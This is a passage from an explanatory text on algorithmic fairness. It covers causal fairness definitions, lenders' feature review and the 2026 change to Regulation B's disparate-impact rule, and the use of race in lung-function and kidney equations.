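Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, make a more general case against building fairness into the rules for decisions. They imagine a college with a limited number of places. Its admissions officers all want more graduates, but they differ in how much they value admitting students from an underrepresented group. They score an applicant with features x as

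u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to that group, otherwise 0),

where λ is zero or more and differs between officers. (It is unrelated to Sharma's λ.) An admissions policy is **strongly Pareto dominated** if every officer prefers some other policy that the college can afford.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants whose race affected their educational opportunities, which in turn affected their preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test score. For each causal fairness definition they tried, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. They then proved that this is typical. For almost every population, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness, or several related definitions, is strongly Pareto dominated. The proof needs these assumptions:

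- **Shared preferences within groups.** The officers rank applicants from the same group in the same order and agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all. They may disagree only about how to weigh one group against another.
- **No large ties.** Applicants' scores vary continuously, so no substantial share of them has exactly the same score.
- **Worthwhile applicants in every group.** Each group includes some people whom the officers would want to admit.
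- **Exceptions are rare.** "Almost every" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but a population drawn at random from a smooth range of possibilities would have no chance of being one.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across groups both among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not. Any policy that is not dominated admits everyone above a cut-off, which may differ by group. The number of places and the requirement of equal rates among those who would graduate together fix the cut-offs, so the rates among those who would not graduate would be equal only by coincidence.

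Counterfactual fairness is even more restrictive. In the college example, the only policies that satisfy it give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their race or test score. If the applicant with the highest chance were of the other race, their test score could have been anything, so their chance in that case is an average over everyone in the other group. The definition requires this average to equal the highest chance, so everyone in the other group must have that chance too. The same argument, starting from someone in that group, shows that everyone in the first group also has it. If the college also recorded age, and race did not affect age, it could base admission on age alone.

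This stronger result depends on how race affects scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that if changing race shifted every applicant's score by the same amount, the college could use cut-offs that differ by that amount, but they consider such a uniform shift unlikely in practice. The same assumption makes residuals counterfactually fair. Silva, who defends counterfactual fairness, agrees that the assumption is strong and recommends more work on methods that give a range of possible counterfactual outcomes instead of a single exact answer.

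Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding. It requires that rejected applicants from each group would have had the same chance of graduating if they had been admitted. A policy can satisfy it without being dominated, but not in the college example, where the underrepresented group has a lower average graduation rate.

A defender of causal fairness can reply that the theorem ranks policies only by their results, while someone who objects to the influence of race on an admission decision may accept fewer graduates to avoid it. The theorem also assumes that officers agree about who deserves a place within each group, but an officer who gives extra credit for succeeding at a poor school may not rank applicants by predicted graduation. Finally, the theorem does not show how much a fair policy loses in general, or rule out an undominated policy that comes close to satisfying a definition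 of causal fairness.

The law also limits the alternatives. Undominated policies generally have to use each applicant's group, and may set a different cut-off for each group. In *Students for Fair Admissions*, as Fagan recounts, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-based admissions programmes that lack measurable objectives and use race in a negative way. An American college may therefore be unable to adopt the policy that every officer in the example prefers. Nilforoshan and colleagues concede that choosing policies by their consequences is hard, because an institution has to estimate the effects of its decisions and find out what people value.

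These replies are a better defense of the moral case for the definitions than of the practical case. If an institution plans to adopt counterfactual fairness because it expects more members of a disadvantaged group to benefit, the theorem is a good reason to check that expectation first.

### When a person acts on the prediction

Many predictions go to a loan officer, judge or doctor who makes the final decision and can usually see or guess the person's group. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that hiding the group from the model can make these decisions less fair.

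Suppose a loan officer believes that group Q's default rate is 10 percentage points higher than group P's among applicants who are otherwise alike, when the true difference is 4. A model that is blind to group gives these applicants the same estimate, which provides no evidence against the officer's belief, so the officer adjusts the estimate and still treats the groups as 10 points apart. A model that uses group shows a difference of 4. If the officer gives this evidence and the earlier belief equal weight, the difference falls to 7, and with enough evidence it approaches 4. If software made the decisions alone, the blind model would produce the smaller difference, 0 instead of 4.

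Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 people recruited online, who made 14,248 guesses about how others had scored on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, together with an average score for similar people. Some saw averages that combined men and women, and others saw separate averages for each. Participants who saw combined averages rated women below men, although women had done slightly better. The gap in ratings was indistinguishable from zero among those who saw separate averages.

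The experiment supports the model less directly than it first appears. The participants mostly misjudged how education relates to scores for men and women. Participants with combined averages rated men and women of the same age and education about equally, while those with separate averages favoured women more. Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary.

They extend the argument to features that closely track the group, writing that removing these proxies may increase disparities because the predictions become less informative about the true differences between groups. They do not prove this separately or test it in the experiment, but the mechanism is the same. If the loan officer's model loses every feature that reveals the group, its estimates can no longer correct the officer's belief in a 10-point difference. The argument assumes that the officer wants to be accurate and will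 change their mind when shown evidence, so it does not apply to someone who simply prefers one group.

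## Applying the conditions to lending

A lender might predict default from an applicant's income, length of credit history, postcode, age and the loan-default rate of the school they attended. None of these features meets every condition. In the verdicts below, the protected attribute is race unless stated otherwise.

| Feature | Time order | Proxy capacity | Net relevance | Allowable difference | Measurement |
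|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Fails | Some | Yes | Usually accepted | Fails if records miss casual wages |
| Length of credit history | Fails | Low for race, high for age | Yes | Disputed | Weak for thin credit files |
| Postcode | Fails | High | None in the loan graph | Hard to defend | Describes the neighbours |
| School's default rate | Fails | Depends on the threshold | Yes | Hard to defend | Describes other students |
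| Age | Passes | Low for race, but age is itself protected | Yes | Within legal limits | Passes |

The time-order rule excludes the four features that race can influence and allows only age, because race does not affect an applicant's date of birth. But age is the only one of the five features that US credit law explicitly names as a protected attribute. A lender therefore has to repeat the review for every attribute the law covers.

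Length of credit history is also a stronger proxy for some attributes than for others. It was only weakly related to race in the Federal Reserve's data, but a long history reveals that an applicant is not young, since hardly anyone aged 25 has a 20-year credit history. A reviewer who tests only for race will miss the link to age.

Time order and relevance conflict on whether lenders may use income. Income, credit score and debt all correlate with race, and Fagan suggests that the law lets lenders use them because they predict repayment so well. Relevance is the better guide here, because a lender that ignores income cannot tell whether an applicant can afford the loan, and an unaffordable loan harms the borrower as well as the lender.

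The conditions come closest to agreeing on postcode, although the verdict on its relevance depends on the causal graph.

The school's default rate is harder to judge. Suppose default depends only on income, and 20% of low earners default but only 5% of everyone else. At one school, 60% of borrowers become low earners, so the school's default rate is 14% (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5). At another, 20% do, so the rate is 8%. If the schools' graduates also differ in income within each race, the school's rate has net relevance, but it adds no information once the lender knows each applicant's income. A lender that uses it anyway counts the first school's 14% rate against graduates whose own risk is 5%. If Black students are more likely to attend the first school, they are also more likely to be treated as riskier because of their classmates' defaults.

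### How lenders sort their variables

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders check their models. The interviews took place before the federal rules changed in 2026. Every participant who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team dedicated to this work, but the methods varied widely.

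Many lenders begin by rating the model's risk, which is highest for models that approve or price loans. A reviewer then reads through the features, looking for protected attributes and obvious stand-ins, and considers whether each feature is "intuitively related to credit worthiness". Next comes a statistical check for features that correlate strongly with a protected attribute. One regulator said that institutions often sort the results into three lists:

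- **Red** features are "not allowed in models".
- **Yellow** features need further analysis.
- **Green** features have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

Income would probably go on the green list and postcode on the red one. The school's default rate belongs on the yellow list at best, since it predicts default but is also a suspected proxy for race. The lists combine two of the conditions, relevance and proxy capacity, but the reviewer does not check whether race influenced the feature. Green features may also reveal race in combination, so a model built entirely from them still needs testing as a whole.

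Lenders also test their riskiest models for disparate impact. A common measure is the **adverse impact ratio**, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 42% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.70. One participant's institution instead compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered the risk low if the model did not widen the historical gap between groups. This test is weak because a model can reproduce that gap by using postcode or any other feature that reveals the group.

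When a model fails, many lenders look for a **less discriminatory algorithm**, one that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most participants said they mainly drop one feature at a time and retrain the model. This can miss features that substitute for each other. If a lender drops the school's default rate but keeps the school's name, the model can learn much the same thing from the name. A few participants described a more thorough search, in which the lender trains thousands of candidate models and picks the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance.

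People constantly disagreed about how much performance to give up. One participant described modellers who would reject an alternative with a KS statistic of 0.49 because the original had 0.50. Another said that modellers would argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". Yet some of the same companies let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. If a lender tolerates that much decline to save itself work, it is hard to see why it should not accept a smaller loss for a fairer model.

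Many lenders also keep data on race away from the people who build the models, to avoid any suggestion of disparate treatment. Modellers may then have to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. One institution gave its modellers an automatic tool that estimates bias, but limited how often they could run it because they could infer demographic information from enough runs.

Testing for disparate impact mostly covers race and sex. One engineer said companies were not very interested in testing for other attributes because regulators seemed satisfied. The whole process could therefore be completed without anyone measuring the link between credit history and age.

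Participants said lenders do this work mostly because regulators examine them regularly, and much less because of the threat of lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". What lenders will do after the change in federal rules therefore depends a lot on which parts of the review regulators still expect.

### The effects test before July 2026

Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised disparate impact from 1977 until July 2026 under the name "effects test". Disparate impact does not require intent to discriminate. A lender could defend a practice by showing a "legitimate business need" that it could not reasonably meet as well by means with less disparate impact.

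Suppose the lender with the ratio of 0.70 refuses everyone whose school has a default rate above 10%. Another model, based on income and the applicant's own repayment record, has the same losses but approves 50% of Black applicants and 58% of white applicants, so its ratio is 0.86. Under the effects test, this second model would have been a strong argument against the cut-off. Relevance alone did not protect a feature if the lender could predict default equally well without it.

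The test left partly open whether cost savings count as a business need. The answer can decide a case like the one Fagan describes, in which a lender relies heavily on ZIP code and argues that its model is cheaper to run than a less discriminatory one based on credit scores.

### What the 2026 rule changed

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, abolished the effects test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. Under the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), neutral criteria are unlawful only if they function as proxies for protected characteristics and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on those characteristics. A lender may therefore keep the school cut-off, even with the better model available, unless someone proves that the lender chose or used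 it to discriminate.

The CFPB's main argument is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, contains no phrase about effects. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Supreme Court took this phrase to refer to the effects of an action, which is partly why it allowed disparate-impact claims under that law in *Inclusive Communities* (2015).

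Opponents replied that the Supreme Court had used "on the basis of" when it established disparate impact in *Griggs*. They also cited the instruction in a 1976 Senate report that courts use *Griggs* as a guide to the credit law. The Court has never decided whether that law allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have assumed that it does and two have held so, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those judgments on other grounds.

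*Inclusive Communities* is also awkward for the CFPB because the Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers property loans and, like the credit law, has no phrase about effects. The CFPB answers that this section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if such claims did not exist, and that the credit law has no comparable exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on one exemption, and a court could easily interpret the two laws the same way.

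### How intent changes the review

Under the effects test, the reviewer mainly asked whether the lender needed the feature. Under the new wording, the reviewer first asks whether the feature is a proxy for a protected attribute, then whether the lender uses it with discriminatory intent. Regulation B now allows a feature that is not a proxy, however large a gap it causes, and even a strong proxy if the lender uses it without discriminatory intent.

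Relevance still matters, but as evidence of the lender's purpose. If postcode has no net relevance, a lender will struggle to explain why it uses postcode, and a court may infer that the purpose was to exclude a group. The school's default rate is easier to explain because it predicts default. Time order and measurement hardly matter under the new wording. A lender may use incomes that past discrimination has lowered, or credit files that are less accurate for one group, unless its purpose is to disadvantage that group.

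The consequences are less clear when a lender discovers a proxy and keeps it. Suppose a proxy test flags the school's default rate, and the lender keeps the feature because it improves accuracy. The lender now knows about the association, and as Fagan argues, a very strong association can be evidence of a deliberate choice. But the lender may know about the effect without wanting it. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that statistics alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but the agency left the question to the courts.

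Because of the word "advantaging", a lender that picks a feature to raise approvals for Black applicants may also be acting with a forbidden purpose, if the feature functions as a proxy for race. Some searches for a less discriminatory algorithm could fit this description. Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may continue estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined to add this to the regulation, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed.

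A cautious lender could respond by testing less for proxies, since test results could show what it knew. One of the lawyers whom Black and colleagues interviewed warned that testing without a legal duty could add to a company's legal risk. Less testing would be bad for applicants, because nobody can correct a proxy without first finding it.

### Lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in federal court in the District of Columbia in May 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, summarises the complaint. The Alliance argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the CFPB's analysis of costs and benefits was inadequate, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. It also objects that the public had only 32 days to comment. The Alliance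 did not seek temporary relief, so the suit did not stop the rule from taking effect in July.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in the federal court for Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that they challenge the end of the effects test and two other changes. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The other restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and no longer lets for-profit lenders use race or sex to decide who is eligible. The National Consumer Law Center represents these plaintiffs, so its accounts of the rule come from one side of the dispute.

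Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported a second suit in an ongoing legal battle. If either court sets the rule aside, the effects test could return to Regulation B. Lenders that dismantle their testing now would then have to rebuild it, and might have to defend decisions made in the meantime.

### Mortgages and state law

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. In January 2026 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC points out that the claims rest on the Supreme Court's reading of the Act itself. A bank that uses postcode in both its mortgage and car-loan models therefore faces different federal tests for the same feature. It may have to justify the effect on Black mortgage applicants, whereas for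 car loans, under the CFPB's reading, only the bank's purpose in using postcode matters.

The Fair Housing Act covers race, sex, disability and family status, among other attributes, but not age. If a mortgage lender's use of credit history puts younger applicants at a disadvantage, they cannot challenge that effect under the Act.

Borrowers can also argue in court that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, even if the CFPB disagrees. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means. Such a claim is slower and less certain than one the regulation supports, and the borrower would have to persuade a court to reject the agency's interpretation.

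State law may matter more for credit cards, car loans and student loans. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, and some of these laws cover disparate impact or protect more groups than federal law does. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule on 15 December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the rule as the association presents it. State officials have named credit history and minimum income requirements among the practices the rule covers. A person challenging a lender may use national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants,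 and does not have to show that the gap between groups is statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative would have achieved its goal.

A lender can still use income or credit history under this rule if it can justify them, so even features on the green list need a defence. The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids, and that the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero reported on them on 4 September.

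The objection about statistics has some force, because national figures can show an income gap that does not exist among a particular lender's applicants, and small differences can arise by chance. The objection about race-conscious choices is weaker. A lender can replace a school's default rate with the applicant's own repayment record because the record is better evidence about that applicant, and this gives no one a preference by race.

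### School default rates and the Earnest settlement

The US Department of Education publishes a **cohort default rate** for each college, a measure of how often its students default on their loans. Regulators have objected to lenders' use of this figure for more than a decade. In a review of the use of educational data, Senator Warren's office cites a 2012 CFPB report, which found that minority students are concentrated at schools with high default rates. Lenders that use the rate could therefore charge these students more than equally creditworthy white students at other schools. The advocacy group Protect Borrowers recounts in *This Was Always the Plan but Regulators Shouldn't Accept It* that in 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation ordered the student lender Sallie Mae to stop using the figure.

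Lenders have used a school's default rate in two ways. SouthEast Bank used it as a cut-off in its programme for refinancing student loans. According to the Justice Department (2025), which accused the bank of racial discrimination, until April 2021 the programme refused graduates of schools whose default rate was above a certain level. A cut-off like this excludes those graduates even if they have a high income and a perfect repayment record.

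Earnest, a student loan company, gave the rate a weight in its score for refinancing applicants, so other features could compensate for it. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* that this still made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million. According to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the company must also stop using the rate, although the state says Earnest had already dropped it from the refinancing model in September 2017.

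The case involved relevance as well as disparate impact. People at Earnest had chosen the model's features and weights, and the state alleged that the company had no firm procedure for checking whether those features predicted default. It also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model predicts whom the company would have approved, which is a poor substitute for predicting who will repay.

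The settlement requires Earnest to test its lending models for fairness every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must also keep an inventory of its models, including the data used to train them. These duties would help a reviewer more than a ban on one feature would, because a lender can replace a banned feature with another that has the same effect.

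Massachusetts argued that using the default rate violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and therefore state consumer law, and that it was also an unfair practice under state law in its own right. The CFPB's new rule weakens the first argument because the allegation concerned effects, not intent. The second argument does not depend on Regulation B, so a state could still bring a similar case.

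### Age in credit scoring

Age is the only protected attribute that Regulation B lets a lender put directly into a credit-scoring model. The lender must derive the model from data, show that it is statistically sound, and check regularly that it still predicts risk, for example by comparing the share of late payers at each score level. Where a person judges applications without such a model, that person may use age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant's income will fall because they retire before the loan ends.

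Even a sound model must not count age against elderly applicants, whom the regulation defines as those aged 62 or over. It must give them at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group. Suppose a model gives 10 points to applicants under 30 and 25 points to those aged 30 to 61. It must then give at least 25 points to those aged 62 or over, and may give them more, even if the lender's records show that they default more often than the middle group. Applicants under 30 do not have this protection, so the model may give them fewer points because of their age.

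This exception is relevant to the length of credit history. When the Federal Reserve controlled for age, the weights on credit history became stronger. This suggests that among people with equally long histories, the older ones were somewhat riskier, so a model that received age would tend to give them lower scores. Regulation B forbids that for elderly applicants. A lender could still include age when training the model, to get more accurate weights for credit history, and then leave age out when making predictions.

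The treatment of age is hard to derive from any of the conditions. Lenders may count age against younger applicants but not against elderly ones. Yet age predicts default, and neither race nor past discrimination distorts a date of birth, whether the applicant is young or elderly. The rule reflects a judgement that elderly people need more protection, and lenders have to follow it whatever the tests of relevance show.

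### Credit checks in the European Union

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to base creditworthiness checks on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the loan. Lenders may not use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, or information from social networks in these checks.

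Income and past repayments clearly belong in such a check. Postcode and a school's default rate are harder to justify because they describe other people's circumstances. A lender could argue that they help to predict default, but under the directive it must also explain why it needs them when it already knows the applicant's own finances. This requirement is close to the stricter kind of relevance, which is what a feature adds to all the others.

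EU law also prohibits **indirect discrimination**, which resembles disparate impact and does not require intent. This matters when a lender's motives are hard to prove. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe "masking", in which a company uses postcode, or a less obvious combination of features, to hide deliberate discrimination. In their invented example, 90% of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A company that rejected this group could claim it never considered skin colour. In the United States, someone challenging this practice under the new Regulation B would have to prove its purpose, but under the European rule the effect could be enough unless the company justified the practice.

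Some features may be unfair even though they are not proxies for any protected attribute. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. If such numbers do not correlate with ethnicity or sex, a proxy test will not detect a problem and discrimination law may not apply. For consumer credit, the directive's necessity requirement is a simpler basis for objecting, since a lender would have to explain what the letter adds to its knowledge of the applicant's finances.

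## Applying the conditions to medicine

A high predicted risk usually hurts a loan applicant, but in medicine it often brings help, such as a scan, a drug or a place on a transplant list. Errors in either direction can harm patients, who may take a drug with side effects for no benefit if the model overstates their risk, or go untreated if it understates it. A reviewer therefore has less reason to keep group differences out of a medical model and more reason to check that they are accurate.

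Equal treatment is also harder to define. Manski (2025) points out in *What is the general Welfare?* that when a treatment works better in some groups than in others, nobody can equalise both treatment rates and health outcomes. Suppose a drug cures 80% of patients in group P and 50% in group Q, and nobody recovers without it. A hospital that treats half of each group cures 40% of group P and 25% of group Q. To cure 40% of group Q, it would have to treat 80% of that group.

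### Height, a blood marker, deprivation and race

In the verdicts below, race is the protected attribute. Doctors already use all four features: height to judge lung function, creatinine in the blood to judge kidney function, neighbourhood deprivation to predict heart disease, and recorded race for all three purposes.

| Feature | Time order | Proxy capacity | Net relevance | Allowable difference | Measurement |
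|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Fails | Low for race, high for sex | Yes | Usually accepted | Accurate, but body proportions vary |
| Creatinine | Fails | Low | Yes | Accepted as a sign of need | Also reflects muscle |
| Neighbourhood deprivation | Fails | Depends on segregation | Probably | Depends on the use | Describes the neighbours |
| Recorded race | Is the attribute | Complete | None, by definition | Disputed | Less accurate for non-white patients |

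Height fails the time-order rule because it depends partly on childhood nutrition, which discrimination can affect. But without height, a model would wrongly classify short people as having weak lungs. The more serious problem is that two people of the same height can have trunks of different lengths, and trunk length affects healthy lung volume. If average proportions differ between groups, so will the average healthy lung volume at a given height.

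Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. Race can affect its level in the blood through untreated high blood pressure, which damages the kidneys. A lender might hesitate to use a feature with that history, but a doctor wants the model to detect the damage, whatever caused it. A muscular patient with healthy kidneys can also have a high level, so the reviewer should focus mainly on how well creatinine measures kidney function.

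Deprivation scores summarise an area's poverty, schooling and housing. Including them in a heart-risk model can help people who need preventive treatment get it, although a lender would struggle to justify using postcode, a similar feature.

Net relevance assumes that the attribute is already known, so recorded race has none. It is more useful to ask how much race adds to the other features, which depends on what those features are. Were, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*, describe a model that predicted deaths in hospital more accurately for Black patients once it included location, income, wealth, language and education. They also warn that US administrative databases record race less accurately for non-white patients, and that racial categories differ between countries and change over time. A weight learned for race in one hospital may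 therefore be wrong in another.

### How a lung test decides what is normal

In a spirometry test, a patient breathes in fully and blows as hard as possible into a machine. The machine records the volume of air expelled in the first second, called FEV1, and the total volume, called FVC. To interpret a result of 2.6 litres, a doctor needs to know how much a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would blow. A **reference equation** gives this expected value.

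The doctor can divide the measured volume by the expected one, which gives the **percent predicted**, or calculate a **Z-score**, which is the distance between them in standard deviations. The usual lower limit of normal is the 5th percentile of healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 falls below it.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) recount in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* how race entered these equations. In the nineteenth century, Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation doctor, reported a 20% "deficiency" in the lungs of Black people. In 1974, Rossiter and Weill attributed a smaller difference among asbestos workers to body build and proposed a correction factor of 1.132, which makes a Black person's expected volume about 12% lower. But in a survey published in 1990, 53% of 181 laboratories in the United States and Canada applied no correction.

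The main American and European societies of lung specialists began recommending race-specific equations in 2005. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published a set called GLI-2012, with separate expected values for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. For people outside these groups, it used the average of the four.

If pollution and dangerous jobs have damaged the lungs of many Black people, a race-specific equation treats part of that damage as normal. A Black patient then has to be sicker than a white patient before a doctor sees anything wrong. This concern led to GLI-Global in 2022, a single equation that does not take race as an input. Its developers weighted the same data so that each of the four groups counted equally, and the two societies now recommend it for everyone.

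### The assumption inside the race-averaged equation

GLI-Global's developers described it as making no assumption about how far social conditions explain group differences in lung function. Adibi and Sadatsafavi dispute this. For people of the same age, sex and height, let W be the expected value for white people under GLI-2012, B the value for Black people, and G the value for everyone under GLI-Global. Then

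φ = (G − B) / (W − B)

is the share of the Black–white gap that no longer counts as normal. If φ is 0, the new equation accepts the whole gap as healthy variation. If φ is 1, it holds Black patients to the white standard, as if harmful exposures explained the entire gap.

To estimate φ, Adibi and Sadatsafavi used data on 9,878 adults, including 2,089 Black adults, from a US national health survey. They moved the expected values for Black adults towards those for white adults in steps, and found that the resulting Z-scores best matched GLI-Global's at 62%. For Asian adults, the best match was at 39%. In earlier work on the same survey, they and other colleagues had estimated that social conditions explain 26.3% of the Black–white gap in FEV1 and 6.6% of the Asian–white gap.

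The difference between race-specific expected values can change a diagnosis. Suppose the expected values are 3.0 litres for Black people and 3.5 for white people, and a clinic investigates anyone who blows less than 80% of the expected value. A Black patient who blows 2.6 litres reaches 87% of the value for Black people but only 74% of the value for white people, so the clinic would investigate only if it used the value for white people.

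| Share of the gap attributed to exposures | Expected FEV1 | Percent predicted | Investigated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (race-specific) | 3.00 litres | 87% | No |
| 26% (empirical estimate) | 3.13 litres | 83% | No |
| 62% (as in GLI-Global) | 3.31 litres | 79% | Yes |
| 100% (white standard) | 3.50 litres | 74% | Yes |

White patients' scores move in the opposite direction. A white patient who blows 2.7 litres scores 77% on the white standard and 82% on the averaged one, so the clinic would no longer investigate.

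The 62% figure is a by-product of the averaging, and the calculation doesn't measure anyone's exposure to pollution or poverty. If the developers had averaged only the Black and white values, with equal weights, φ would have been 50% whatever the causes of the gap.

But the 26% estimate does not show that 62% is too high or that the other 74% of the gap is innate. Such an estimate can include only the conditions that a survey records, and the adults surveyed may have breathed bad air as children without any record of it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi present the 62% as a description of how GLI-Global works and make no claim about the true share.

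The two GLI equations also share flawed race labels. At some study sites, investigators assigned one race to every participant, and all the data on Black people came from the United States.

### Why a crude equation predicted death better

A reference equation is hard to validate because it predicts how much air patients would blow out if they were healthy, and the patients who take the test often are not. Researchers have instead checked whether its scores predict later illness and death. In a study by Diao and colleagues, race-specific and race-averaged equations predicted 11 clinical outcomes about equally well. Supporters of removing race from the equations cited results like this to argue that medicine lost nothing by doing so.

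Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested that reasoning with a deliberately bad equation that predicts the same FEV1 for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. They compared its AUC with those of the two GLI equations among people who had smoked or had a respiratory diagnosis or symptoms.

| Outcome | Race-specific | Race-averaged | Same value for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
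| Overnight hospital stay in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

The crude equation predicted death best because its scores still reflect age. Lung volume falls as people get older, and older people are more likely to die. An ordinary reference equation adjusts for age so that a healthy 80-year-old does not look ill. The crude equation gives that person the same score as a sick 50-year-old who exhales the same volume, which helps predict who will die first but does not help find lung disease. Its advantage nearly disappears for symptoms, where age matters less.

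The same mechanism may partly explain the race-averaged equation's smaller advantage over the race-specific one. The race-averaged equation's scores still differ by race, and race predicts death for many reasons unrelated to the lungs. A fairer comparison would use people of the same age and sex and outcomes that depend mainly on lung disease.

### Treating a patient and screening a job applicant

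The race-specific score works much like the residual in the car insurer's example. Healthy people get the same distribution of scores in every group, so the scores satisfy independence. The race-averaged equation does not take race as an input, but its scores correlate with race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that in most prediction models, by contrast, removing race makes the output less dependent on it.

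For treatment, sufficiency matters more, because patients with the same score should have the same risk. Burney and Hooper found in 2012 that a given forced vital capacity in litres was associated with the same mortality among Black and white people. A race-specific score violates sufficiency because it gives a Black patient the same score as a white patient with larger lung volumes and a lower risk of death. Adibi and Sadatsafavi conclude that race-averaged scores satisfy sufficiency and suit clinical care.

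Employers use the same scores to decide who is fit for work such as firefighting. Suppose a fire service requires 80% of the expected FEV1. The person who blew 2.6 litres qualifies under the race-specific equation but not under the averaged one, even though the averaged equation would help the same person get a diagnosis. For this reason, the US cotton dust standard of 1978 required employers to adjust for race, to protect Black applicants from discrimination.

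Neither equation is a good test of fitness for work. A firefighter needs a certain amount of air to climb stairs with equipment, and that amount does not depend on what is normal for their race. An exercise test that imitates the job would be more relevant. Until employers adopt one, the race-specific score harms Black applicants less in hiring, as long as people who pass can do the work.

Even within medicine, the effect of a low score depends on the decision. It can raise a patient's priority for a lung transplant, but it can also lead a surgeon to decide that a patient with lung cancer is too frail for an operation. A hospital that changes its equation should therefore check each decision that uses the score.

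### Two calculators that dropped race

Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. Medical students led the first campaigns to reconsider them, and the movement grew after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Medical societies have since removed race from several calculators, including those for kidney function, heart risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean.

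A widely used 2009 equation for estimating kidney function multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine levels at the same measured kidney function. In the United States, patients can generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their function falls to 20 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the multiplier got 20.9 and could not yet start building up waiting time.

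In 2021, Inker and colleagues published a replacement equation that doesn't use race. The old equation had overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new creatinine equation underestimates it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. Black patients' kidney function therefore now looks somewhat worse than it is, so they are referred and can join the transplant list earlier. But doctors also use the estimate to set drug doses, so some Black patients may get too little of a drug they need, and some non-Black patients may get too much.

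Inker and colleagues also developed an equation that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle. It was more accurate than the new equations with either marker alone, and its errors differed less between groups. For a reviewer, this is the best outcome, because a better measurement replaces race. However, the equation requires a second test, which not every clinic orders.

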